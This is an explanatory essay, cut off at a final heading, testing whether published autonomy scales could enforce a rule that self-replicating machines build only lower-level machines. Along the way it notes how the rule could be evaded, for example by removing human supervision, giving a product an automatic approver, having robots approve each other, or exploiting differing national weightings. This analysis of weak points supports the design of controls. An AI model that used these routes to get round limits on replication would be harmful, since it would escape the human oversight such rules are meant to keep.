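# Levels-of-autonomy scales as a test of whether a machine is less autonomous than its builder

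## The rule that machines may build only lower-level machines

A self-replicating machine can make a working copy of itself, given materials, energy and instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann set out the first detailed design in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Engineers have since proposed such machines for mining the Moon, exploring other planetary systems and manufacturing goods molecule by molecule. Their appeal is that every new machine adds to the capacity for making more. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe a lunar machine that would print most of its parts from local rock. They calculate that one such machine would lead to about two million after thirteen generations if each machine made two offspring per generation.

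Unlimited copying is also the main fear about these machines. Ellery and Eiben name two dangers: a population that grows out of control, and unwanted changes in the form and behaviour of individual machines. The fear is much older than the engineering, and Freitas and Merkle's survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), traces it through fiction and science writing back to the 1910s. They quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg" machine growing into an industrial complex of any size, and warned that unwise use would quickly lead to ecological disaster. In the molecular version, known as "grey goo", microscopic replicators consume everything around them.

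Robots that assemble other robots already exist, but they depend on people for their parts. Amira Abdel-Rahman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds inchworm-like robots that join premade magnetic pieces into structures or more robots, while a computer program calculates how many robots a job needs. The roboticist Hod Lipson says in Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* that runaway replication is not an issue while people have to make the pieces. He adds that later machines might make their own pieces from materials that other robots collect.

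Most proposed safeguards take away something a replicator needs. Ellery and Eiben would make their lunar machines depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth and on metals from a central store at the lunar south pole, so that withholding either supply stops production. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, lists four other methods: making the smallest self-copying unit very large, broadcasting the building program from a transmitter that a person can switch off, keeping a manual step in the process, and using two types of machine that can each build the other type but not their own. Ellery has also suggested a cap on replication cycles, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*.

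The descending rule allows a machine to build only machines of a lower level than its own. A machine at level 5 may build machines at level 4 or below, and a machine at the bottom level may build none. No machine may copy itself, since a copy has the same level as the original.

The rule has no established author. The closest wording is in *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics*, an undated journal entry by the pseudonymous Morosoph on the technology site Slashdot. Morosoph argues that war robots that do not follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics should not reproduce, and that if they must build other robots, these should have "a lower complexity" and "carry the same condition". Otherwise, Morosoph reasons, copying errors that favour a robot's own survival would spread, and robots would slowly evolve to be selfish. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* applies a related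 idea to building instructions, which each machine may pass only to a lower level.

Machines sometimes build lower-level machines even without a rule requiring it. The World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* (2015) describes a "mother" robot that built hundreds of "children" without a human designer. The children were too simple to become mothers, although according to the article there is no reason why later ones could not. Freitas and Merkle recommend a similar arrangement as policy, with replicators staying inside a controlled factory and making simpler products, such as medical devices, that cannot replicate.

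Morosoph's "complexity" is hard to quantify. Autonomy looks more promising, because engineers have graded it since the 1970s and several published scales divide it into numbered levels. Autonomy here means the extent to which a machine acts without the involvement of a person or another user. It differs from capability, which is what a machine can do, whether or not anyone allows or designs it to do so unasked. If an existing autonomy scale could define "lower" in the descending rule, regulators could use it to test any builder (a machine that makes another machine) and its product (the machine it makes). In software, the builder is an agent and the product is an agent that it writes or configures.

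### What "lower" can mean

A number on a machine's label does not always rank the machine. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished nominal numbers, which only name things, from ordinal numbers, which also rank them. The numbers on football players' shirts are nominal, while the mineral hardness scale is ordinal because a harder mineral always has a higher number. By Stevens's test, a scale is nominal if it still serves its purpose after any two of its numbers are swapped.

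The descending rule needs only ordinal numbers, which don't have to be evenly spaced. The gap between levels 1 and 2 may be far larger than the gap between levels 4 and 5. People could still follow the rule with nominal numbers, which are only labels, but it would be arbitrary. For example, a coach could tell players to pass only to teammates with lower shirt numbers, and the passing would soon stop, but shirt numbers don't affect who can pass to whom.

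A total order ranks every pair of items, as with whole numbers, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose an inspector gives each machine one mark for how far it moves unsupervised and another for how much it decides, and calls one machine lower than another only if neither of its marks is higher and at least one is lower. A machine with marks (1, 1) is then lower than one with (3, 1) or one with (1, 3), but the inspector cannot rank those two against each other. This differs from a tie, in which two machines share a level and the descending rule clearly forbids either to build the other.

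An ordering is well-founded if it has no endless descending chain. The whole numbers from zero upward are well-founded because a countdown from any of them must end. A countdown from 5, for example, has at most five steps. The negative whole numbers are not well-founded, because −1, −2, −3 and so on descend forever. The positive fractions are not well-founded either, because 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on keep getting smaller without reaching zero.

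A well-founded ordering guarantees that any descent ends, but it doesn't always limit the number of steps. If the levels are the whole numbers plus a "top" level above all of them, the first step down from the top may land on ten or on ten billion. The rest of the descent is finite, but no one can give its maximum length before that first step. A scale with a fixed number of levels avoids this problem.

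### Why every line of descent stops

Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, devised a notation while discussing von Neumann's question of whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. M is a class of machine types. For each type m in M, O(m) is its offspring, the set of types that m can build, and c(m) is a rough measure of m's complexity. These relations can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every type and an arrow from each m to every member of O(m). A type that can copy itself has an arrow back to its own dot.

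If every arrow in this graph points to a type with lower c, complexity can only fall from one generation to the next. Ordinary manufacturing looks much like this. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, describes a strong instinct, "well founded in experience", that a factory is far more complex than whatever it makes. Its example is a Lego factory thousands of times as complex as the toy cars it assembles. Von Neumann wanted to show how machines could escape this decline, whereas the descending rule would deliberately require a decline in autonomy level rather than complexity.

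The proof that building must then stop is short. Number the levels of a scale from 0 to n − 1 and write L(m) for the level of machine m. Under the descending rule, if m builds p, then L(p) < L(m). Take any line of descent m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on, in which each machine builds the next. Levels are whole numbers, so each step lowers the level by at least one, and after k steps

L(mₖ) ≤ L(m₀) − k.

No level lies below 0, so k cannot exceed L(m₀), which is at most n − 1. A line of descent therefore contains at most n machines, counting the first. On a six-level scale, the longest possible line is a founder and five generations of products. Programmers use the same argument to prove that a loop will halt, by finding a whole number that falls with every pass and cannot go below zero.

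The argument also excludes cycles. If type A built type B and type B built type A, L(B) would have to be both lower and higher than L(A). The rule would therefore forbid the paired machines that Sitaker recommends. Sitaker considers these pairs safe as long as operators never let both types build at the same time, since exponential growth needs both construction programs and all the raw materials together. Unlike that safeguard, the rule's guarantee does not depend on operators' timing.

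The proof makes no use of what the levels measure. It would work equally well with shirt numbers.

### How many machines the rule still allows

A limit on the length of each line is a weak limit on the number of machines. Suppose that each machine builds b others, all one level below itself, and that machines on the bottom level build none. One machine at the top of an n-level scale then leads to a total, including itself, of

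1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹ = (bⁿ − 1) / (b − 1).

Freitas and Merkle give the smallest interesting case, in which one machine builds two others and each of those builds two more, making seven machines in all. The total rises steeply in larger cases.

| Products per machine | Six levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 111,111 | 1,111,111,111 |
| 100 | 10,101,010,101 | about 10¹⁸ |

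These figures are maximums. If a level 5 machine builds a level 2 machine, it skips two generations, so that branch has fewer machines. Still, ten products per machine is modest for a factory, and at that rate a ten-level scale would permit more than a billion machines without breaking the rule.

The cap on products per machine accounts for much of the limit on the total number of machines. Ellery and Eiben's figure of two million comes from a formula that uses powers of three because every machine survives each generation and builds two more. If each machine stopped for good after building its first two, thirteen generations would give 16,383 machines.

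Without a cap, the descending rule does not limit the number of machines. A level-1 machine could build one level-0 machine a day forever without breaking the rule. The rule would slow growth, though. Suppose every machine above the bottom level builds one machine a day, always one level down, and each new machine starts work the next day. After 30 days, a single founder at the top of a six-level scale would have led to 174,437 machines, while unrestricted self-copying at the same pace would have produced more than a billion. After a year, there would be about 53 billion machines even under the rule.

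Physical limits would probably stop the growth before that. Freitas and Merkle note that replicators grow exponentially only while they have abundant materials and energy, enough space, and somewhere to put their waste. Six-sided machines that spread across a flat surface by casting off copies from their sides can double for only five generations. After that, neighbours block the inner machines, and only those at the edge of the colony can add copies. The descending rule imposes none of these limits, so a designer who wants to limit the number of machines has to add a separate cap.

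Even the guarantee that lines end depends on how the scale is designed. Suppose an agency replaces whole-number levels with an autonomy score between 0 and 1 that can have any number of decimal places. A builder that scores 0.8 could make a product that scores 0.79, which could make one that scores 0.789, and so on without end, even though every product ranks strictly below its builder. Requiring a minimum drop restores the guarantee. If each product must score at least 0.05 less than its builder, a line starting from 0.8 can have at most sixteen generations of products.

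### What the ordering has to provide

The wording of the descending rule, its proof and the gaps in that proof give six conditions for an ordering that supports the rule. The ordering must compare any builder with any product, be strict, be well-founded, track building power, still hold after delivery, and be checkable.

The rule covers every act of building, so every builder must be comparable with its product. If the ordering is only partial, someone has to decide whether a machine may build another when the scale doesn't rank the two. Permitting this would be dangerous because machines marked (3, 1) and (1, 3) could build each other indefinitely without either ever building a machine of equal or higher rank. Forbidding it is safe, but blocks some products only because the scale doesn't rank them against their builders.

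Strictness matters because the looser phrase "no higher than its own level" would let a machine build its equal, and hence itself. A coarse scale makes the strict rule more restrictive, because two quite different machines can share a level, and then neither may build the other. Any scale with a fixed, finite set of ranked levels is well-founded, which the shrinking score was not.

A machine's building power, written O(m) in McMullin's notation, is the set of machines it could make if it had the parts and the instructions. An ordering tracks building power if a machine's level limits that set, so that a low-level machine cannot make one on its own level or a higher one. The proof does not need this condition because it assumes that every machine follows the rule, in which case any numbering works. The condition matters when a machine breaks the rule.

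A product can have less machinery than its builder and still be able to copy itself. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* illustrates this with two imaginary desktop factories. One takes in pressurised acetylene, turns it into tiny standard blocks and assembles the blocks into goods. The other takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them, with perhaps a tenth of the functions. The acetylene factory can build the block factory, but neither can build an acetylene factory. Engineers could fairly easily design the block factory to copy itself, since it only has to assemble blocks and could consist entirely of blocks. If machines are ranked by how much mechanism they contain, the block factory is the lower of the two, so the descending rule lets the acetylene factory build it even though it is the one that can replicate. Nobody has built either machine,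 but the argument does not depend on their details.

The rule would still forbid the block factory to make a copy. But if the ordering ignores building power, only the prohibition prevents copying, and it has to hold in every product. In the family of 111,111 machines, 100,000 are on the bottom level and may build nothing. Suppose each of them could build a top-level machine, and one in 100,000 did so because of a fault, a copying error or tampering. Each complete family would then found another on average, and the limit on the length of a line would no longer have any effect. If bottom-level machines are unable to build, the same faults would not lead to replication.

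A machine's level must also stay constant, because the proof treats L(m) as fixed. Suppose a level-5 machine builds a level-2 machine, and the new owner installs software that raises it to level 5. The upgraded machine may now build another level-2 machine, whose owner can do the same. Each act of building follows the rule at the time, but the chain can continue forever.

The last condition is that someone other than the builder can establish the product's level before the product starts building. A faulty builder may label its products wrongly, so its labels are poor evidence. Morosoph would have people destroy any robot that can build robots but does not carry the rule, which requires that people can identify such robots. Stevens made the general point that measurement is never better than the operations by which people carry it out. An inspector can check little if a scale's levels rest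 on a manufacturer's statement of intent.

### An assembly cell and the vehicle it builds

An ordinary builder and its product are a useful test for any scale. The builder is an assembly cell, a group of robot arms bolted to a factory floor. It follows a set program to assemble one model of vehicle from parts people supply. One technician watches it, clears jams and can stop it at any time. The product is a driverless vehicle that delivers parcels through city streets. It chooses its route and deals with traffic by itself, and it can call a remote operator when it cannot work out how to proceed.

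The cell ranks higher as a replicator because it can build vehicles, while the vehicle can build nothing. This line of descent therefore ends after one step, with or without a rule. The vehicle seems more autonomous, at least at first sight, because it travels among the public without a driver, while the cell repeats a program under a technician's supervision. If a scale ranked the vehicle above the cell, the rule would forbid the cell to build the vehicle, a harmless product. The same scale could permit a dangerous product. If the vehicle had robot arms and could assemble a cell, the rule would allow it to do so because the cell ranks lower. Only the ban on the cell building another vehicle would then keep the two from multiplying.

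## Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation

Whether the delivery vehicle is more autonomous than the cell that built it depends on what autonomy means. On one long-standing view, autonomy is the computer's share in making and carrying out decisions. A machine has little autonomy if a person chooses its every action, and a great deal if its computer chooses and acts without having to inform anyone.

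The best-known scale built on this view comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviews how people and computers could jointly control vehicles that search the seabed, recover objects and handle them with mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine that a person operates from a distance. Human divers were reaching their depth limits, and no robot of the time could do one-off jobs unaided, so the practical course was to add some computer control to a machine that a person still directed.

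The two engineers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms the computer or takes over. For example, an operator might teach an arm a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. When the operator presses a button, the arm turns the nut, pulls to test whether it is free, repeats this until it is, and hands control back. The computer determines when to stop turning, although the person decides that the nut should come off.

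Sheridan explains the scale's purpose in a later textbook, O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. People tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and the scale was meant to show that there are levels in between.

### The ten levels

Designing Buildings' *Automation*, an article on a construction industry website, lists the levels in a form close to the original. In paraphrase, they are:

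| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes the decision, then hands the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether it should happen |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
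| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to cancel it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job when told to, and reports only if it decides the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

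Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, sort the ten levels into four groups: remote operation by a person (level 1), "ask then do" (levels 2 to 5), "do then tell" (levels 6 to 9) and full autonomy (level 10). Level 6 fits its group loosely, since the person hears about the action before it happens. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports. For self-replicating machines, the step from 9 to 10 matters more, because the computer starts a job on its own initiative only at level 10.

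Later authors shortened the list and changed some of its meaning. At the original level 1, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the human does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. In the shorter wording, the computer gives no help at level 1, only suggests one course of action at level 4, and decides everything and ignores the human at level 10. This description of level 10 blurs the difference between working unsupervised and choosing to start.

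The numbering also differs between versions of the scale. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), a computer at level 10 carries out its decisions and informs the human only if it decides to, which is roughly the original level 9. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, written for oil and gas engineers, gives a revised list of eight levels. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) keeps ten levels but puts human approval at level 4 and a human veto at level 5. A machine labeled "level 5" might therefore need permission before it acts, or it might go ahead unless someone objects, depending on the version. A regulator would have to choose one version and apply it to every builder and product.

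### The case for using the scale

The list has much of what the descending rule needs. Its numbers are ordinal, and there are only ten of them.

The scale is also general because its ten levels do not refer to water, vehicles or arms. It can describe any task that involves a decision, and others have since applied it to oil wells, construction, software development and extracting information from text. An inspector can ask whether the computer waits for approval in a factory as well as in a vehicle.

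The levels also affect how easily a person can stop runaway copying. At level 5, a machine that builds other machines needs a person's approval for each one, so a person can stop the process by saying no. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless someone notices the plan and cancels it in time. At level 7, the new machine already exists when the person hears about it.

Still, Sheridan and Verplank did not design the scale as a test for approving machines. Critics complained that it gave no guidance on using it to design systems, and Sheridan replies in the O'Reilly textbook that the original paper was never meant to give any.

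### Rating the cell and the vehicle

The assembly cell runs its program without asking permission. If a panel shows the technician each vehicle once it is finished, the cell is at level 7 for assembling vehicles. An inspector who counted the technician's stop button as a chance to cancel might choose level 6 instead.

The cell could also be rated level 1. Engineers wrote every step of its program, so people arguably made all the decisions and the cell only carries them out. The choice between levels 1 and 7 depends on whether the relevant decision is how to assemble a vehicle or whether to go ahead with the next step, and the scale does not specify which.

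The vehicle's rating depends on the situation. In ordinary traffic it drives to its destination and contacts the remote operator only when it needs to, which is level 9. If it proposes a way round a blocked street and waits for approval, it is at level 5, two levels below the cell. The cell then outranks a vehicle that travels freely through a city, because the cell tightens the next bolt without waiting for approval.

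This result seems odd because the scale doesn't measure how much there is to decide. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, distinguish automation, the machine's share of a task, from technical autonomy, how independently it performs that share. They point out that two self-driving cars can both be fully automated even if one always responds to the same information in the same way while the other learns and exchanges data with other machines. In these terms, the cell is highly automated but has very little technical autonomy.

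The ratings also depend on who is at work. Suppose the factory sends the technician home and the cell keeps running exactly as before. It can no longer be at level 7, because there is nobody to tell. The original wording has no good place for it, since the cell does not choose its own jobs. The nearest fit is level 10 in the shorter wording, where the computer acts without regard to any human. The same happens to the vehicle in ordinary traffic if its remote operator leaves. The descending rule then gives different answers for the same two machines:

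| Who is on duty | Cell | Vehicle | May the cell build the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician and remote operator | 7 | 9 | No |
| Remote operator only | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Technician only | 7 | 10 | No |
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | No, because they tie |

In the second row, the factory gets permission to build the vehicle by removing supervision from the cell, which a safety rule should not reward.

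The vehicle's rating at the blocked street does not change in this way. It stays at level 5 because its design still requires approval, but approval never comes, so the vehicle remains stuck. At level 6, it would go ahead unless someone cancelled, and nobody would be able to cancel.

Goodrich and colleagues explain that staffing has such an effect because the ten levels take a machine's capability for granted and describe a relationship in terms of who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in what the machine does. They propose a different ordering based on a robot's "success potential", the set of all the ways it can reach its goal within a time limit. One robot ranks above another only if its set contains everything in the other's and more.

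Under this definition, human help can raise a robot's level, because it lets the robot succeed in more situations. The vehicle's level would fall if its remote operator left, because a blocked street could then end its trip. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the vehicle's level would stay the same or rise if the operator left.

The capability ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Goodrich and colleagues ran three control policies through 50 trials of a simulated maze in which the robot usually slipped in an unintended direction. The weakest policy reached the goal only twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where the best policy failed. The best policy therefore did not rank above the weakest, because neither succeeded in every trial where the other did.

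### One task, one person and one computer

A level on the 1978 scale describes how one person and one computer divide one task. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes a similar idea from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi: an agent that depends on another agent to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent for that task, but may be autonomous from it in other tasks.

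A machine with several tasks therefore has several levels. The cell is at level 7 for assembling vehicles but at level 1 for choosing which model to make, because people choose and the cell carries out their choice. Clearing jammed parts does not fit even the original level 1, in which a computer carries out the job, because the technician does it by hand. The vehicle is at level 9 in ordinary traffic, level 5 at a blocked street and level 1 for choosing which parcels to deliver.

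The descending rule needs one number for each machine, or at least a way to compare two lists of numbers. If each machine's highest level counts, the vehicle ranks above the cell, 9 to 7. If the lowest counts, they tie at 1. An average would be meaningless because the levels need not be evenly spaced. Comparing the machines task by task doesn't work either, because the cell assembles and the vehicle drives. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues began to rate separate functions within a task, which gives each machine more numbers.

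A regulator could avoid most of this by rating only one task, the building of other machines. The cell would be at level 7, and the vehicle, which builds nothing, would have no level and could be placed below level 1. The rule would then let the cell build the vehicle, which is the sensible answer. This is probably the best way to adapt the scale to the descending rule, but it still does not measure what a machine is able to build. A robot that could build a whole factory would rank below the cell if it had to ask first.

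### When the supervisor is a machine

Each of the ten levels refers to a human, but a self-replicating machine may work far from any human. Its builder could take over much of the human supervisor's role. A description of human supervision of automation published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society includes planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring the result. A builder that programs and tests its product does much the same work.

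If only humans count as supervisors, a product that needs approval only from the machine that built it is as unsupervised as one that needs no approval. Both belong at level 10, or as near to it as the wording allows. A builder that no person supervises is also at level 10, so it may not build such a product, because a product must rank below its builder. Unsupervised machines could therefore build only products that people supervise. That would be a strong safeguard, but most of the protection would come from the human supervisors rather than from the ranking.

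The alternative is to let machines count as supervisors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does so for software by allowing an agent's user to be either a human or an AI. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* also has a second list of levels in which an AI approves or vetoes a human's decisions. That list still pairs one AI with one human, so it does not cover a machine that supervises another machine.

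If a machine could count as the supervisor, low levels would be easy to obtain. A builder could give its product a small program that approves every request. The product would be at level 5 because it waits for approval, but it would behave like a machine that needs none. Two robots could also approve each other's plans, which would put both at level 5 with no person involved.

Even with honest supervisors, the numbers would no longer be comparable, because each would measure independence from a different supervisor. Suppose a technician supervises the cell, which is at level 7, and the cell supervises its product, which is at level 5. The cell's level describes its independence from the technician, and the product's level describes its independence from the cell.

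A regulator could fix this by counting an approval only if it traces back to a person. The product would then be at level 5 if the cell passed each of the product's requests to the technician, and would count as unsupervised if the cell answered them itself. This rule gives all the levels a common starting point, but it demands a lot of human attention. In the family of 111,111 machines described earlier, a person who had to approve every act of building would face 111,110 requests.

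### Scoring the first three conditions

The scale does not meet the first condition because it cannot compare every builder with every product. It compares tasks done under human supervision, but whole machines often have no task in common or no human supervisor. A regulator could bring the scale close to meeting the condition by fixing one version of the list, rating only the task of building, placing machines that build nothing at the bottom, and tracing every approval to a person. These choices are not part of the scale, and different ones would produce different rankings.

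The scale meets the second condition, strictness, because no number is lower than itself. But two almost identical machines can have different numbers. Suppose a cell at level 8, which reports only when asked, builds a second cell with the same arms, the same program and one extra line of code that reports each finished job. The second cell is at level 7, so the rule allows it, even though the rule was supposed to prevent self-copying.

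The third condition, well-foundedness, is the easiest to meet, because a line of descent has at most ten machines under the original list and at most eight under PetroWiki's. However, the machines in a line could all have the same hardware and differ only in their approval and reporting settings.

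## Multi-dimensional scales and the case against levels

The assembly cell got several numbers on the ten levels of automation, one for each of its tasks. Some engineers would keep all the numbers and describe a machine by a profile, a list of marks in a fixed order. Others would drop levels altogether. A profile describes a machine more fully than a single level does, but it is harder to say whether one profile is "lower" than another.

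### Four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help engineers decide which parts of a system to automate, and how far. They divide a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. They judge a design mainly by its effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation, and whether they become complacent or lose skills.

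Rating the four functions separately removes an ambiguity in the cell's rating. On the 1978 list, the cell could be at level 1, because engineers made every decision in advance, or at level 7, because it assembles vehicles without human approval. A profile records both facts, with a low mark for choosing actions and a high mark for carrying them out. With ten points for each function, an inspector might give the cell (3, 2, 1, 9). The delivery vehicle watches traffic, interprets it, picks a route and drives, so it might get (9, 9, 8, 9). The vehicle scores higher on three functions and the same on the fourth, so it ranks above the cell, and the descending rule forbids the cell from building it.

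In other pairs, neither machine ranks above the other. Suppose a construction robot that scores (7, 5, 3, 8) surveys a site and does the physical work largely unaided, but people make most of the decisions. It builds an inspection robot that scores (5, 5, 6, 4), which often decides for itself what to examine but leaves much of the handling to people. The inspection robot scores lower than its builder on the first and fourth functions, the same on the second and higher on the third.

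### Three axes for unmanned systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored a broader framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Government laboratories, the armed forces and contractors worked on it in seventeen workshops between 2003 and 2007. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a machine by three scores: how independent it is of people, how complex its missions are, and how complex its surroundings are.

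A washing machine shows why the workshops wanted more than one score. It runs a wash cycle without human help, but few engineers would call it highly autonomous. The workshops eventually reserved the term "level of autonomy" for human independence and treated the other two scores as its context. A regulator could get a total order by ranking machines on human independence alone, but the washing machine would then outrank many robots.

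Each axis runs from 0 to 10 and combines several measurements. Those for human independence include how much of the plan people wrote beforehand and the share of the mission during which an operator interacts with the machine. In a draft table, the operator's share is between 66% and 95% at the low levels and between 6% and 35% at the high ones, and it approaches zero at level 10. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the precision they need and how much planning the machine does during the mission.

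Huang and colleagues propose measuring the difficulty of a robot's surroundings by dividing the number of moves open to it by the number acceptable for its mission. In the middle of a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only one move in ten is acceptable, the ratio is 10, and if none is, it is infinite. But the ratio is 1 for both a railway and a tunnel through rubble, because each offers only one way forward, although the tunnel may be much harder to get through. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second measure for how tight a fit the route is.

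The framework can cover both machines in the test case, because Huang and colleagues suggest that an entire automated factory could count as an unmanned system, with production orders as its missions. The vehicle has more complex surroundings and is probably more independent, since people wrote the cell's whole plan. Either machine could score higher on mission complexity. Huang and colleagues give driving through busy traffic as an example of a complex task, but they also count precision and the coordination of simultaneous actions, which a cell with several robot arms needs. Even if the cell scores higher on missions, it doesn't rank above the vehicle it builds, because the vehicle still has more complex surroundings. Neither machine would then rank above the other. If the cell doesn't score higher on missions, the vehicle ranks higher.

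A harder problem is that the same score may not mean the same thing for different kinds of machine. Huang and colleagues ask whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle when both act without human help. They answer that the two might share a number although their contexts are totally different, and they leave open whether people can compare machines from different programmes at all. They suggest that engineers might have to compare aircraft only with aircraft, or small machines only with small ones. The descending rule could not work within such limits, because builders and their products are often different kinds of machine.

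### Profiles of AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, apply the idea of a profile to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with limited outside control. They use four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without external direction. Its grades adapt a scale for self-driving cars.
- Efficacy is how strongly an agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters to people.
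- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing one directly, to generating new goals without limit.
- Generality runs from no ability at any task to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

They rate four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; two language models from 2022 and 2024; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
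|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs among AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and Waymo have a clear order. AlphaGo is below both Claude and Waymo, and ChatGPT-3.5 is below Claude. Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than either language model but less generality, because it can only drive. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but is lower on every other dimension.

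The Waymo car is much like the delivery vehicle, so (4, 4, 4, 2) is a reasonable profile for both. The cell might get (2, 3, 2, 1) because it does a range of automated tasks while a person stays ready to take over, has limited effects on the physical world, follows a long sequence of steps towards one goal, and has a single speciality. An inspector who thought a stream of new vehicles was a more substantial effect could raise the cell's efficacy to 4, which would only match the car's.

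The vehicle clearly rates higher than the cell, which is the wrong order for self-replication because only the cell can build anything. Efficacy comes closest to measuring what a machine can build, but it also covers every other kind of effect on the world.

Efficacy also combines the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment it acts in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a 3 to an agent with complete control of a simulation, to one with moderate influence that works through people, and to one with slight effects on physical objects. They accept that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting. If effects and environment were graded separately, no two of these agents could be ranked against each other. Splitting one dimension into two can therefore make tied agents impossible to rank.

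### How often two profiles can be ranked

Chance gives a rough idea of how common unrankable pairs could be. Suppose that a builder and its product each get four marks from 1 to 10, and that every mark is equally likely and independent of the rest. There are 100 equally likely pairs of marks on any one dimension. The product's mark is lower in 45 of them and equal in 10, so the chance that it is no higher is 0.55. The chance that it is no higher on all four dimensions is

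0.55⁴ ≈ 0.0915.

This includes the one case in 10,000 in which the two profiles are identical, which the rule excludes. Subtracting it leaves 0.0914, so the product falls strictly below its builder about 9% of the time and strictly above it equally often. In the remaining 82% of cases, each machine is higher than the other on at least one dimension, so the pair can't be ranked.

| Dimensions | Product strictly lower | Unrankable |
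|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 67% |
| 4 | 9% | 82% |

Each added dimension describes the machines in more detail but leaves fewer pairs that can be ranked. Four dimensions are few compared with the measurements in ALFUS, which has only three axes but builds each from several measurements. A regulator who compared machines measurement by measurement could rank very few pairs.

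A real machine that scores high on one dimension will often score high on others, so clear rankings are more common than they would be with random marks. On scales from 0 to 5, random marks would leave about 77% of pairs unrankable, compared with half of the pairs in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, although its four systems are too few to establish a rate. A designer who knew the rule could also keep a product's marks low. So the 82% figure is not a prediction of how many products a regulator would reject.

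Still, a useful product often does something its builder cannot. The construction robot's owner wants an inspection robot because it makes decisions that the construction robot leaves to people. Forbidding unrankable pairs is the safe choice for a regulator, but it would block the inspection robot for making the decisions that make it useful.

### Adding up the marks

Regulators could avoid unrankable pairs by adding up each machine's marks. The construction robot's total is 7 + 5 + 3 + 8 = 23 and the inspection robot's is 5 + 5 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the construction robot ranks higher and may build the inspection robot.

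This total gives all four functions the same weight, and changing the weights can change the result for the same two robots. A regulator who worries most about machines that choose their own actions might triple the third mark. The construction robot then gets 7 + 5 + 9 + 8 = 29 and the inspection robot gets 5 + 5 + 18 + 4 = 32, so the rule forbids the product. If the regulator only doubles the third mark, the robots tie at 26, and the rule still forbids the product.

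Differences between regulators' weights would be dangerous. Suppose one country uses equal weights, a neighbouring country triples the third mark, and both robots can build. The construction robot can legally build the inspection robot in the first country. If the inspection robot then crosses the border, it can legally build another construction robot. The pair could multiply forever without breaking either country's version of the rule.

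Even an agreed set of weights would rest on weak foundations, because adding ordinal marks treats steps that may be uneven as equal.

The ALFUS workshops ran into the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues consider weights on linear and logarithmic scales, and weights that change as the machine works. For now, they allow only a weight of 1 for measurements that count and 0 for those that do not. They also list three profiles, in the order missions, surroundings and independence: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). Each profile adds up to 15, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether that total means anything. The general view at the workshops was that a single number is too simple.

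One of their draft schemes supports that view. It scores each of the three axes from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. A machine with scores of (2, 2, 2) gets 6. So does one with (3, 3, 0), which carries out complex missions in difficult surroundings but works entirely by remote control. A regulator who used this total to measure autonomy would rate a machine with no independence the same as one with a fair amount.

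### What a certificate could state

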